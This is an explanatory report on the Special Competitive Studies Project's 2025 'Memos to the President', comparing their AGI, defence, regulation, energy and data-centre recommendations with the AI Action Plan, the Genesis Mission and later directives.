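# The Special Competitive Studies Project's "Memos to the President" on AI and Technology Competition, 2024–2025

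## What are the Memos to the President, and how could they reach the government?

The "Memos to the President" are fifteen short policy papers on technology and competition with China. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank in Arlington, Virginia, published them between January and March 2025, as Donald Trump returned to office. They are transition memos, a familiar genre in Washington. People outside government publish such memos in the weeks around an inauguration to tell a new president what to do first.

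Many think tanks write memos to the president. The Stimson Center's *The 2024 Presidential Inbox* (2024) was the fifth of its kind, and GMF's *A Foreign Policy Memo for the New Administration* covers China, Ukraine and technology, among other subjects. Nobody in government has to read these memos, so think tanks have to find their own readers. Transition briefings, by contrast, are part of the official handover, and civil servants prepare them for the president-elect's teams. According to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Agency Transition Guide* (2023), these briefings cover an agency's operations, budgets, personnel and pending decisions.

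SCSP formatted its memos to look like official papers. Its memo on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, opens with a subject line, a purpose and a list of objectives, then compares the United States with China and ends with recommendations. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and the memo describes it as arriving in levels rather than on a single day. The papers are short. SCSP's *Future Tech Transition* (2025) is five pages long and *Defense Transition* (2025) is seven.

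### Who wrote them

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. It delivered its final report in 2021 and closed on 1 October of that year. Four days later Schmidt announced SCSP, and much of the commission's staff moved to it. According to the magazine AI Today (2025), the form of the new group was Henry Kissinger's idea. In the 1950s he had led the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's Special Studies Project, which brought together experts from business, the military and universities to write reports on American policy.

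Schmidt founded, chairs and funds SCSP, which is a subsidiary of the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the family's private foundation. SCSP describes itself as bipartisan, and the makeup of its board of advisers supports this. Michèle Flournoy and Robert Work held senior Pentagon posts under Barack Obama, while Mac Thornberry was a Republican congressman and Nadia Schadlow helped draft Trump's 2017 National Security Strategy.

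Ylli Bajraktari, SCSP's president and chief executive, was executive director of the NSCAI and, before that, chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term. So the people behind the memos knew how a White House works, and some had worked in Trump's.

### The cover letter

SCSP introduced the series with *Cover Letter from the CEO*, addressed to the incoming administration. In it, Bajraktari argues that the world has become more dangerous for the United States because China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are more assertive and cooperate more closely, and because new technologies, above all AI, are disrupting the existing order and increasingly determine how powerful a country is. He presents China as the clearest case of both developments and makes winning the AI competition the purpose of the series. Bajraktari mostly asserts these claims without supporting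 them, assumes that AI is a contest with a winner, and does not discuss the dangers of racing.

Three groups of questions follow. Under "Preparing for Transformative Technologies", Bajraktari asks whether the country has organised itself for AGI, how AI's demand for electricity could help renew the energy sector, and what quantum computing will mean for cybersecurity. This group also covers biotechnology and its risks, advanced manufacturing, and how to avoid being surprised by a rival's technology again. "Economic and Geopolitical Competition" covers a trade order free of Chinese mercantilism, technology sharing with allies, and the worldwide spread of technologies that favour freedom. In the last group, "National Security in the Age of AI", he asks what the goals of foreign policy, defence and intelligence should now be, and how the responsible departments should adopt AI.

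### The fifteen memos

The dates in the table are the days on which SCSP released a podcast episode about each memo, as listed in MyPodcastData's directory *Explore every episode of the podcast Memos to the President*. The episode notes link to the finished text, so a memo may be a little older than its date here.

| Memo | Episode date, 2025 | What SCSP wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence | 10 January | A national effort to reach AGI before China |
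| Foreign policy | 14 January | American technology platforms abroad and a State Department built around technology |
| Techno-economic order | 16 January | Trade and technology ties among allies that deny rivals strategic technology |
| Department of Commerce | 16 January | A department reorganised for technological rivalry |
| Future technology | 21 January | A lead in the foundational technologies, from AI and chips to biotechnology and energy |
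| Intelligence | 22 January | Foreign technology as a top target, and a new home for open-source intelligence |
| Defense | 24 January | A lead in AI and digital warfare, and a rebuilt arms industry |
| AI governance | 28 January | Oversight of high-consequence uses, simpler rules elsewhere and a national data strategy |
| Robotics | 4 February | National goals for robotics and an industry that does not depend on China |
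| Advanced manufacturing | 6 February | AI in factories and a larger, reorganised set of manufacturing programmes |
| Allies and partners | 11 February | A new alliance structure for developing and protecting critical technology |
| Quantum computing | 25 February | More federal money, a moonshot and a unit for offensive capabilities |
| Advanced networks | 27 February | Leadership in 5G applications and 6G, and the removal of Chinese equipment worldwide |
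| Microelectronics | 5 March | Far more energy-efficient AI chips and help for chip start-ups |
| Talent | 11 March | Technical training for workers, students and civil servants |

Biotechnology is one of two subjects in the cover letter that appear to have no memo of their own. The future technology memo includes it as one of several foundational fields. SCSP's main paper on the subject is its National Action Plan for biotechnology, which it released in April 2023 as part of a different series (SCSP, 2023).

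The other is energy, on which SCSP published two papers in October and December 2024, before the memos began. SCSP seems to treat them as companions to the series rather than part of it. The evidence for this is indirect, and the best of it is in the citations. A footnote in SCSP's *Pooling Comparative Advantage Memo* (2025), the paper on allies, cites the foreign policy memo under the series title, "Memos to the President". The AGI memo's notes cite a 2024 energy paper as a "National Action Plan", next to SCSP's 2023 plans for computing and networks. The podcast also has no episode on an energy memo.

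The podcast has the same name as the memos, which causes some confusion. It began in January 2025 with SCSP's analysts explaining the memos, and SCSP's *AGI with PJ Maykish* announced it as a source of ideas for "the incoming administration". An episode from that month, "Urgent Memo to the President on DeepSeek", was about an SCSP newsletter on the Chinese AI company, not one of the fifteen papers. After all the memos had appeared, the show became a general interview programme. The feed of Bajraktari's *Memos to the President* (2025) runs to at least 30 April 2026, when the guest was Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Remarks on the podcast in 2026 therefore do not show what SCSP recommended in early 2025.

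Some of the memos' vocabulary needs explaining:

- A moonshot is a large, publicly funded programme with one ambitious goal and a deadline.
- Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models.
- Export controls are rules that require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them.
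- A full-stack export package is a bundle of American chips, cloud services, models and applications that companies sell abroad together, with government support.
- An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
- Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law on the same matter.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Trump had ordered it in an executive order of 23 January, and *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names the three officials who put it together over 180 days: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, special adviser on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan has three pillars: faster innovation, AI infrastructure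 at home, and international diplomacy and security. The White House (2025) counted over 90 federal policy actions in it and promised to take them within weeks and months. The plan's introduction, which the blogger Chiang reproduces, gives the objective only as "to articulate policy recommendations". This matters for any comparison with the memos, because a line in the plan does not by itself bind an agency, spend money or change the law. Trump also issued three accompanying executive orders that do direct agencies to act, on permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and ideological neutrality in the models that the government buys.

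### Evidence of a route from memo to policy

In the trailer for SCSP's podcast *Memos to the President*, Bajraktari invites listeners to imagine experts "hand-delivering their boldest ideas directly to the President". There is no evidence that anyone delivered these memos that way. The evidence on how they could reach the government consists of a public procedure, some claims by SCSP and a fair amount of contact with officials.

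The memos could have reached the government through a call for comments, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published in February with a deadline of 15 March. SCSP responded, according to Bajraktari in *Winning the AI Race*, a newsletter that came out shortly after the plan. This is SCSP's own account, and the newsletter gives few details of what the submission contained. All fifteen memos were out by 11 March, so SCSP could have drawn on any of them. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the request drew over 10,000 comments in total.

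In the same newsletter, Bajraktari points out where the plan matches SCSP's advice. The plan's approach to infrastructure "echoes" the submission and the future technology memo, and its support for exporting full-stack packages is "consistent with" a recommendation that SCSP first made in 2022. Bajraktari claims similar agreement on export controls, digital permitting and the use of AI in defence, but never says that the White House took an idea from SCSP. Some of the matches are loose. For example, the plan calls for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations that may have burdened AI companies, and Bajraktari finds this in line with SCSP's wish to concentrate oversight on high-consequence uses. But a government can reduce its scrutiny of companies without concentrating its oversight on anything. The newsletter also lists only matches, so it can't be used to identify the recommendations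 that the White House passed over. The 2022 date of the export recommendation shows that SCSP was early, but also that the idea had been in circulation for years before the memos repeated it.

SCSP's formal reaction was warm and somewhat careful. On the day of the plan's release, SCSP (2025) said the plan's pillars "align broadly" with the group's long-held vision. Bajraktari called the plan "a critical component" of winning the competition, which is less than the comprehensive national strategy SCSP had been asking for. The next day, the White House reprinted his statement in a long list of endorsements.

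That list is a good reason for caution about influence. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) includes Bajraktari's praise among statements from American Beverage, the National Association of Realtors and the Oil and Gas Workers Association. Several others quoted there also saw their own advice in the plan. Anthropic, the AI company, said that many of the recommendations reflected its response to the same request for comments, and the National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors was pleased to find several of its proposals. With over 10,000 comments and more than 90 policy actions, many organisations could find a match. Some of them may have influenced the plan, but a match alone cannot show which ones did.

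SCSP clearly had access to officials. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke with Bajraktari at an SCSP event, in an interview released in June 2025, six weeks before the plan. General David Allvin, the Air Force chief of staff, did the same that month, and Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, appeared in February 2026. In these public interviews, the officials mostly explained their own policies to SCSP's audience. None of the plan's three authors was a guest in the 31 episodes released before it.

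Other routes are harder to judge. It is unclear whether SCSP staff took jobs in the administration or presented the memos' ideas in testimony to Congress. No statement by Kratsios, Sacks or Rubio that they used the memos has come to light, nor has any draft connecting a passage of the plan to a memo. By the day Trump ordered the plan, SCSP had released at least six of the memos, including those on AGI, foreign policy and future technology, so it cannot have written these to fit the plan.

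Four labels describe how closely government policy matched each recommendation. A recommendation is *adopted* if the government took the same measure, *partly adopted* if it took a weaker or different version, *not adopted* if it took no such measure, and *reversed* if policy went the other way. A match does not show that the memo influenced policy. The government may have adopted a measure that SCSP proposed because dozens of other groups wanted it too, or because officials had settled on it before the memo appeared.

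## What did the memos recommend on AGI and national security, and what followed?

The AGI memo is the most ambitious of the fifteen. The memos on future technology, defence and intelligence are more practical and cover some of the same topics for particular agencies.

### The comparison with China

SCSP's AGI memo, *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition*, begins with a prediction that the next level of AGI would arrive in 2025. The prediction is based on a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and an article by Bajraktari, neither of which is an independent source. SCSP then compares the United States and China on current technology, national ambition and infrastructure.

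SCSP puts the United States ahead in current technology, based on language models, private investment, new companies, patents and publications. American private investment in AI was almost nine times China's in 2023, and founders started 897 AI companies in the United States that year. But SCSP warns that American patents and publications could decline as the big companies become more secretive. It also mentions reports that a model from China's DeepSeek had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o.

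SCSP ranked China ahead of the United States on national ambition. Advanced AGI did not exist yet, so SCSP compared how the two governments had organised themselves to benefit from it. China had two institutes in Beijing that openly aimed at AGI, and a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The United States had no named AGI programme. The most ambitious US effort SCSP identified was a $2 billion research campaign that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in 2018.

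In infrastructure, American companies led in chips, cloud computing and the best data centres, while China generated about twice as much electricity and had a much larger 5G network.

SCSP's call for a national effort depends mostly on its comparison of Chinese and American ambitions, which has the least support. Two institutes are weak evidence that China is racing to AGI, though it may well be, and SCSP's source for Xi Jinping's goals is a translation of China's 2017 plan for AI in general. SCSP also assumes that the better-organised government will benefit more, although by its own account the United States was leading without a national programme.

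### What SCSP proposed

SCSP wanted the government to fund several moonshots at once for "acquiring AGI platforms and applications for national security purposes". These would replace what SCSP saw as the Biden administration's habit of running small pilot programmes. It argued that AGI, unlike the space race, "is not a pure hardware game", so the country could afford more than one attempt.

The memo describes only one of these moonshots in any detail, a "world-class AGI cluster" on a military base near Washington. Officials would have AGI applications nearby, and the armed forces could build quickly because they have their own engineers and can get permits fast. The president's AI czar would oversee the project and a general would run it, as in Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's COVID-19 vaccine programme.

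A steering committee would work for six months and report directly to the president. SCSP modeled it on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose scientists and technologists drove the early work on radar and the atomic bomb. A small team of strategists under the vice president would take a longer view of energy, networks and the other technologies AGI depends on.

To fund these proposals, SCSP recommended a national infrastructure bank and new funding vehicles for the moonshots. The bank would offer cheap loans, loan guarantees and equity to large AGI projects, so that private investors would share the cost. SCSP calls its approach conservative and affordable but gives no cost estimate for any of it.

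The rest of the memo covers attack and defence. SCSP thought the government had organised too late for cyber warfare and wanted to avoid repeating the mistake with AGI. It recommended that the National Security Council prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that a rival had turned against the United States, such as those designing biological weapons or running autonomous cyberattacks. The officials who try to stop the spread of chemical, biological and radiological weapons would also take on AGI. They would look for chokepoints in its development and use export controls and international cooperation to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. SCSP also wanted mandatory cybersecurity standards for AGI developers.

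### The dispute over a Manhattan Project

Seven weeks before the memo, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* had proposed a national AGI programme similar to SCSP's. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the top recommendation of the commission's 32 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. SCSP knew of the report, since the defence memo cites it for a definition of AGI.

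The commission asked Congress to set up one programme, while SCSP wanted the president to start several. Neither explained who would build AGI or what the government would own afterwards. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said he expected the work to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

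SCSP's argument for parallel moonshots is weak as it stands. If AGI is not mainly about hardware, it is odd that the memo's one moonshot is a computing cluster and that the bank would finance more infrastructure. The programmes would also bid against one another and private companies for chips and electricity. A better reason for several programmes is that nobody knows which technical approach will work. Operation Warp Speed backed several vaccines for much the same reason, which makes it a closer model than the Manhattan Project. But AI companies were already investing heavily without government money, and SCSP doesn't explain what public moonshots would add.

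The most awkward objection came from SCSP's own chairman, Eric Schmidt. Two months after the memo, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued against a government race to superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Schmidt wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In their view, a country that controlled superintelligence might gain decisive power over the others, perhaps even over their nuclear deterrents. Its rivals would see this coming and sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. An open bid for dominance would therefore make the country less safe.

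In a post introducing the paper *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks called an American "AI Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence "ill-advised". He added on a Lawfare podcast that simply racing ahead is not a robust strategy, because neither country can count on a substantial lead.

This objection applies to the AGI memo. SCSP wanted the United States to prepare attacks on other countries' AGI systems, but did not ask whether China would do the same to a computing cluster outside Washington. To officials in Beijing, an AGI project on a military base with a general in charge would look much like a weapons programme. The memo is unsigned, and it is unclear whether Schmidt disagreed with it in January or changed his mind by March.

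SCSP could reply that it proposed AGI for government use, which falls short of superintelligence, but its promise in the memo of American "dominance for the next century" makes that reply less convincing. SCSP could also question how easy sabotage would be. A commenter on the *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* post argues that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there are dozens of large data-centre campuses to attack. This argument favours several moonshots over one, but offers little reassurance about a single flagship cluster.

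SCSP's best reply is that the danger exists with or without a government project. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves describe corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a government effort might involve, says Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American labs. If so, staying out of the race would not keep American AI secure, and vetted staff and better guards might help. But this is an argument for protecting the labs, and Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to protect models' weights (their trained parameters). The objection is therefore weaker against the defensive half of SCSP's programme than against its moonshots.

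### From moonshots to the Genesis Mission

No national programme to build AGI followed in 2025. The AI Action Plan, which the AGORA database published as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), does not include one. The closest thing is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Energy Secretary Chris Wright also compared it to Apollo, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

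The Genesis Mission's historical comparisons match SCSP's, but its goal is different. It applies AI to science and does not require AGI. The Energy Department is to combine federal datasets and the national laboratories' supercomputers into one platform, then use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The Department of Energy (2025) set a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The order provides no money, and much of the work depends on congressional appropriations.

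SCSP's moonshots were therefore partly adopted, on a generous reading. The Genesis Mission moved somewhat closer to the memo in June 2026, when Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in the national security agencies. In it, he told the energy secretary to use the mission to develop AI for national security work.

The Trump administration has also partly adopted the proposal for a Washington cluster. The AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security data centres and for more classified computing. In NSPM-11, Trump gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for advanced AI computing facilities with high security requirements, along with a test range for national security uses. But a roadmap is only a plan, and the directive mentions neither a site near Washington nor a general to run the cluster.

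As far as these three documents show, neither the steering committee nor the infrastructure bank was adopted. The plan does give the Export-Import Bank and the US International Development Finance Corporation a role, but that role is to help sell American AI abroad.

It is impossible to tell whether the government adopted the recommendation on options for attacking hostile AGI systems. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no instruction to develop them, but it provides for a classified annex, where one would expect to find such an instruction.

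The plan partly adopts counter-proliferation. It includes tighter export controls and assigns the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. However, the plan encourages open-weight models, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.

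### The questions SCSP left open

SCSP ended its list of defensive measures with three problems it did not solve. It asked for "a simple position" on reducing the harm from open models that rivals could weaponise, for rules to protect model weights, and for clarity on the roles of government and business in AGI development. It called the last of these "The Nationalization Issue". These gaps are large because officials can't stop dangerous models from spreading until they have decided what to do about open weights, and someone must be responsible for a moonshot.

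The administration did take a simple, favourable position on open-weight models. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the support as unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from the knowledge Americans shared. Under the AI Action Plan, developers decide whether to release their weights, and the government creates "a supportive environment" for those who do. The government would also help start-ups and academics get computing power and encourage smaller businesses to use open models. The strategic reasoning is that models that become the standard in business and research abroad should be American. SCSP's question about harm gets much less attention. CAISI's tests could reveal that a model is dangerous, but the plan has no rule for what happens if the developer wants to publish the weights anyway. The plan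 therefore only partly adopts SCSP's request.

SCSP proposed binding rules for protecting model weights. The proposal was partly adopted, as the government offered help to "willing" companies instead of regulating them. The plan has agencies work with AI developers against hackers and insider threats. NSPM-11 is more detailed and covers shared threat intelligence, staff vetting and the physical security of data centres. It also covers distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs.

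The government did not nationalise AGI development, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page favours "private sector-led innovation". But Trump used contracts to gain more control over the companies. NSPM-11 tells the national security agencies to make sure no supplier can switch off or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies, and any waiver lasts at most a year. Days earlier, according to FedAgent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*, Trump had issued an order asking companies to submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. SCSP had asked for clear roles but had not discussed this kind of arrangement,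 in which companies keep ownership and the government sets conditions as a customer.

### A technology council and money for science

The main proposal in SCSP's future technology memo, *Winning the Race for the Technology Stack of the Future*, was a White House Technology Competitiveness Council. Experts from government, industry and universities would forecast technologies, write and carry out a national strategy, and set priorities for research spending. SCSP wanted the council in place within 100 days. The NSCAI had proposed a similar body in 2021, and SCSP had repeated the proposal in 2022.

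Trump divided these tasks among existing offices instead. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy oversees the AI Action Plan, according to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026). The president's science adviser leads the Genesis Mission and coordinates the agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, an internal government committee. David Sacks was still the White House's AI and crypto czar in December 2025, according to a photo caption in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Trump has not adopted SCSP's proposed council, which would have outside members and a strategy covering all the main technologies.

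SCSP also wanted funding for AI in science to rise by 50% over five years. That is only about 8% a year before inflation, and the memo gives no starting figure, so almost any budget could be presented as meeting the goal. Neither the plan nor the Genesis order sets a spending target, which suggests the proposal was not adopted.

SCSP's proposals for how to use the money had more success. SCSP wanted shared data platforms and "self-driving labs", where machines run experiments and AI helps decide what to try next. The Genesis order puts federal scientific data on a common platform, which is close enough to SCSP's data proposal to count as adopted. The lab proposal is partly adopted, since the plan recommends investing in automated laboratories in several fields, but the order calls only for a review of what the government already has.

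### Defence and intelligence

SCSP's defence memo, *The Path to an Innovative and Lethal Military* (2025), warned that by 2030 the US military could be only the fourth most powerful entity in America, behind three AI developers. This striking claim has little support, but it explains why SCSP wanted the Pentagon to build closer ties with those companies. SCSP's intelligence memo, *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age* (2025), makes the more ordinary complaint that the agencies spend too much effort on traditional threats and too little on foreign technology.

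| Proposal | Closest measure in the AI Action Plan or NSPM-11 | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| A Joint Warfighting and Innovation Command to design the future force and buy new technology for all the services | None | Not adopted |
| An innovation budget, starting at 1% of Pentagon spending | None; NSPM-11 speeds up the purchase of AI models | Not adopted |
| Pentagon protection for the staff, infrastructure and intellectual property of frontier AI developers | Security partnerships with willing companies | Adopted |
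| A National Open Source Center under the director of national intelligence, with at least 100 extra staff | None | Not adopted |
| Yearly comparisons of American and foreign technology, with briefings for Congress and the public | Regular comparisons of how far national security agencies have adopted AI | Partly adopted |
| National Security Agency (NSA) help in securing American frontier models | Security partnerships through the NSA's AI Security Center | Adopted |

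The three "not adopted" labels are tentative because both policy documents are about AI, and Congress or the Pentagon could create a command, a budget line or an intelligence centre by other means.

The innovation budget, at 1% of the Pentagon's roughly $850 billion budget at the time, would have been about $8.5 billion, compared with the $1.8 billion the department requested for AI in 2025. SCSP wanted the defence secretary to be able to use it to start new projects outside the yearly budget cycle. The Action Plan instead calls on the Pentagon to automate routine work, build a virtual proving ground for AI and secure priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. NSPM-11 gives the military and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that staff can quickly get the newest models from several suppliers. Like SCSP's proposals, these measures are meant to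 speed up adoption, but they leave the Pentagon's structure unchanged.

SCSP also proposed a Digital Warfare Corps for cyber, electronic and information warfare, but neither document creates one. In the same passage, SCSP wanted the Pentagon to build reserve-style ties with experienced technologists. NSPM-11 orders work on a similar idea, a "Strategic Reserve" of AI experts from outside government.

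The intelligence memo matches later policy most closely on foreign AI. SCSP wanted intelligence agencies to put foreign technology near the top of their priorities, and this proposal has been adopted for AI. The plan calls for more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and NSPM-11 instructs the director of national intelligence to prioritize foreign AI that threatens the United States. The plan also has CAISI compare the capabilities of American and rival systems, check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and look for hidden backdoors. CAISI may publish its findings on censorship, which would give the public a small part of the yearly comparison SCSP wanted.

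## What did the memos recommend on regulation, energy and chips, and what followed?

SCSP's AGI programme would have needed a lot of electricity, a steady supply of chips and permission to build. The memos on AI governance and microelectronics and the two energy papers of late 2024 cover these needs. Later policy often resembles SCSP's advice in these areas, especially on permits, but many others were asking for the same things.

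### Which uses of AI to regulate

The guiding principle of SCSP's *AI Governance* is that regulators "cannot and should not regulate every AI use case" and should focus on highly consequential uses, whether harmful or beneficial. The memo does not define highly consequential uses but cites a framework SCSP published in 2023, so agencies would have to decide for themselves which uses qualify, with the help of new training and AI tools.

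SCSP wanted faster approval for beneficial uses of AI in areas such as drug discovery and clean energy. Its model was a Food and Drug Administration procedure that lets the maker of an AI medical device agree on planned updates with the agency in advance, so that each update doesn't need a new review.

The administration has partly adopted this approach. The AI Action Plan cuts rules broadly but has no system for deciding which uses regulators should focus on.

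SCSP also wanted two new officials. A National Kids' Protection Officer at the Federal Trade Commission would bring existing staff into one unit to deal with harms such as sexual exploitation and cyberbullying. The officer would have had little power over companies, because the job was to negotiate voluntary rules with platforms and offer "safe harbors", which shield companies that follow the rules. A national chief data officer at the White House would set common data standards for the agencies and write a national data strategy. The Action Plan creates neither post.

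The government partly adopted a related idea, a shared hub for its datasets, through the Genesis Mission's data platform. That platform is for scientific research, whereas SCSP wanted the hub to help small businesses and ordinary people too.

### State laws

SCSP praised the states as "laboratories for targeted AI governance" but also said that preemption could thwart "overreach". It gave no test for telling an experiment from overreach, which is the central dispute between companies facing strict state laws and the legislators who passed them.

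On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from Trump's budget bill. Three weeks later the Action Plan urged the government to withhold funds from states with burdensome AI regulations, as Lai (2025) reported in *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development*. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for draft legislation to preempt them.

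An executive order can't override state law by itself, so these steps are only a partial adoption of SCSP's recommendation. Withholding money is also less targeted than the approach SCSP had in mind, because it can penalize a state for experimenting.

### The two energy papers

SCSP's *Memo to the President on AI & Energy*, published in October 2024, before the election, lists twelve ideas from a summit SCSP held the month before. Its language would have suited a Democratic president. It says that the climate benefits of clean AI infrastructure "could be enormous", that AI's demand for power could speed up "the clean energy transition", and that the country would probably need a "Grid New Deal". The speakers it quotes include Jennifer Granholm, Biden's energy secretary.

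By December Trump had won, and SCSP's *AI+Energy* (2024) promised to fortify "American Energy Dominance", one of Trump's favourite phrases. SCSP no longer mentioned the climate. It now presented fossil fuels as a source of affordable power in the near term and as part of the long-term energy mix.

The two papers differ more in vocabulary than in what they recommend. Both favour advanced nuclear, fusion and geothermal power, a modern grid, and closer work between the national laboratories and companies. In December, SCSP still wanted faster permits for renewable energy, but its examples of renewable sources were geothermal and advanced nuclear, though few people would count nuclear power as renewable. Its recommendations never name wind or solar.

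SCSP sorted the December proposals by how long they would take:

- **Up to two years:** Agencies would enforce strict deadlines for environmental reviews, move permit applications online and protect the grid against cyberattacks and sabotage. Tax credits and loan guarantees would attract private money.
- **Two to five years:** The government would spend more on energy research and help companies build the first plants of each new kind. It would reduce dependence on China for critical minerals through mining at home, agreements with other countries and recycling.
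- **Beyond five years:** The Energy Department and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission would get high-voltage lines built between the country's separate regional grids. Other agencies would support exports of American energy technology, such as small modular reactors.

Long transmission lines are oddly placed as the last step. They take many years to plan and build, which is a reason to start on them first, and SCSP expected demand to surge before 2030.

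### What happened to the energy proposals

*Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid* (Plautz and Marshall, 2025) describes most of the measures in the table. The reactor deadline comes from one of four executive orders on nuclear power that Trump signed in May 2025. Mondaq's *Summary of Trump Administration's Release of AI Action Plan* mentions PermitAI, an Energy Department project that uses AI to speed up environmental reviews.

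| SCSP's proposal | Closest later measure | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict permit deadlines for advanced reactors | An 18-month limit for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors | Adopted |
| Faster permits for renewable energy | Extra requirements for wind and solar projects on federal land | Reversed for wind and solar |
| Digital permitting | A call for more agencies to join PermitAI | Adopted |
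| A modern grid | Support for grid-management technology and more efficient power lines | Partly adopted |
| Tax credits for new energy | Cuts to wind and solar credits in the budget law of July 2025 | Reversed for wind and solar |
| Federal money for long-distance lines | A cancelled loan for the Grain Belt Express line | Reversed, judging by one project |

The grid recommendation is labeled only "partly adopted" because the plan's goals are so general. Plautz and Marshall noted that when the plan came out, the White House had not yet matched many of these goals to actions by particular agencies. The match on digital permitting is close, but it is poor evidence of the memos' influence because, according to a 2024 report cited in SCSP's own footnote, the Energy Department already wanted to use AI for permits.

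The Grain Belt Express would carry renewable power from the Great Plains to cities in the East. The Energy Department withdrew a conditional loan for the project the day the plan came out.

The plan differs most from SCSP's October paper on power sources. It prioritizes "reliable, dispatchable power sources", meaning plants that operators can turn on when needed. Utility Dive noted that it names enhanced geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion but does not mention renewables such as solar. On power sources, the plan is much closer to the December paper, though SCSP had listed only oil and gas among fossil fuels and the administration also wanted to keep coal plants open.

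The silence is hard to defend if speed is the aim. Wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80% of new American generation in 2024, according to Energy Information Administration figures that Plautz and Marshall cite. A new gas plant takes at least five years because of supply backlogs, and advanced reactors are further off. BloombergNEF, a research firm, forecast that the July budget law would cut additions of wind, solar and storage by 23% through 2030, or about 117 gigawatts. The largest data centres SCSP had in mind would need one to five gigawatts each. The two figures aren't directly comparable because solar panels don't generate power at night, but easier permits would have to produce a lot of new power to make up the loss.

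### Permits and land for data centres

SCSP's *International Techno-Economic Order*, which mostly concerns trade and allies, also proposed an "American Data Center Dominance Initiative". The White House would treat data centres as strategic assets and offer builders a dedicated power supply, priority water rights and quicker permits. It would also designate some sites as critical infrastructure for national security.

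The administration moved quickly on permits. The Action Plan calls for new "categorical exclusions" under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which would exempt data-centre projects from a full environmental review if such projects normally have no significant effect on the environment. According to Mondaq's summary, it also proposes a nationwide permit for sites the size of a modern AI data centre, looser rules under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts, and federal land for data centres and their power plants. Trump signed an order on data-centre permits the day the plan was released, and the law firm Davis Polk (2025) found that it echoed many of the plan's measures. In September the administration took further steps on environmental reviews and permits, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Rolls Out New Action Plan to Speed AI Development* (2025).

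It is uncertain how much time all this saves. James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Plautz and Marshall that an exclusion is no "silver bullet", since opponents can still go to court. He also wondered what an exclusion means when the administration is rolling back the regulations that would contain it. Paige Lambermont of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours deregulation, told Utility Dive that lasting reform requires changes to several laws, which only Congress can make.

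The initiative as a whole is only partly adopted. The plan does not promise data centres the dedicated power and water SCSP wanted, and it even leaves room for limiting their consumption when the grid is under strain. A president probably could not have granted SCSP's request, because the states control most water rights and much of electricity regulation.

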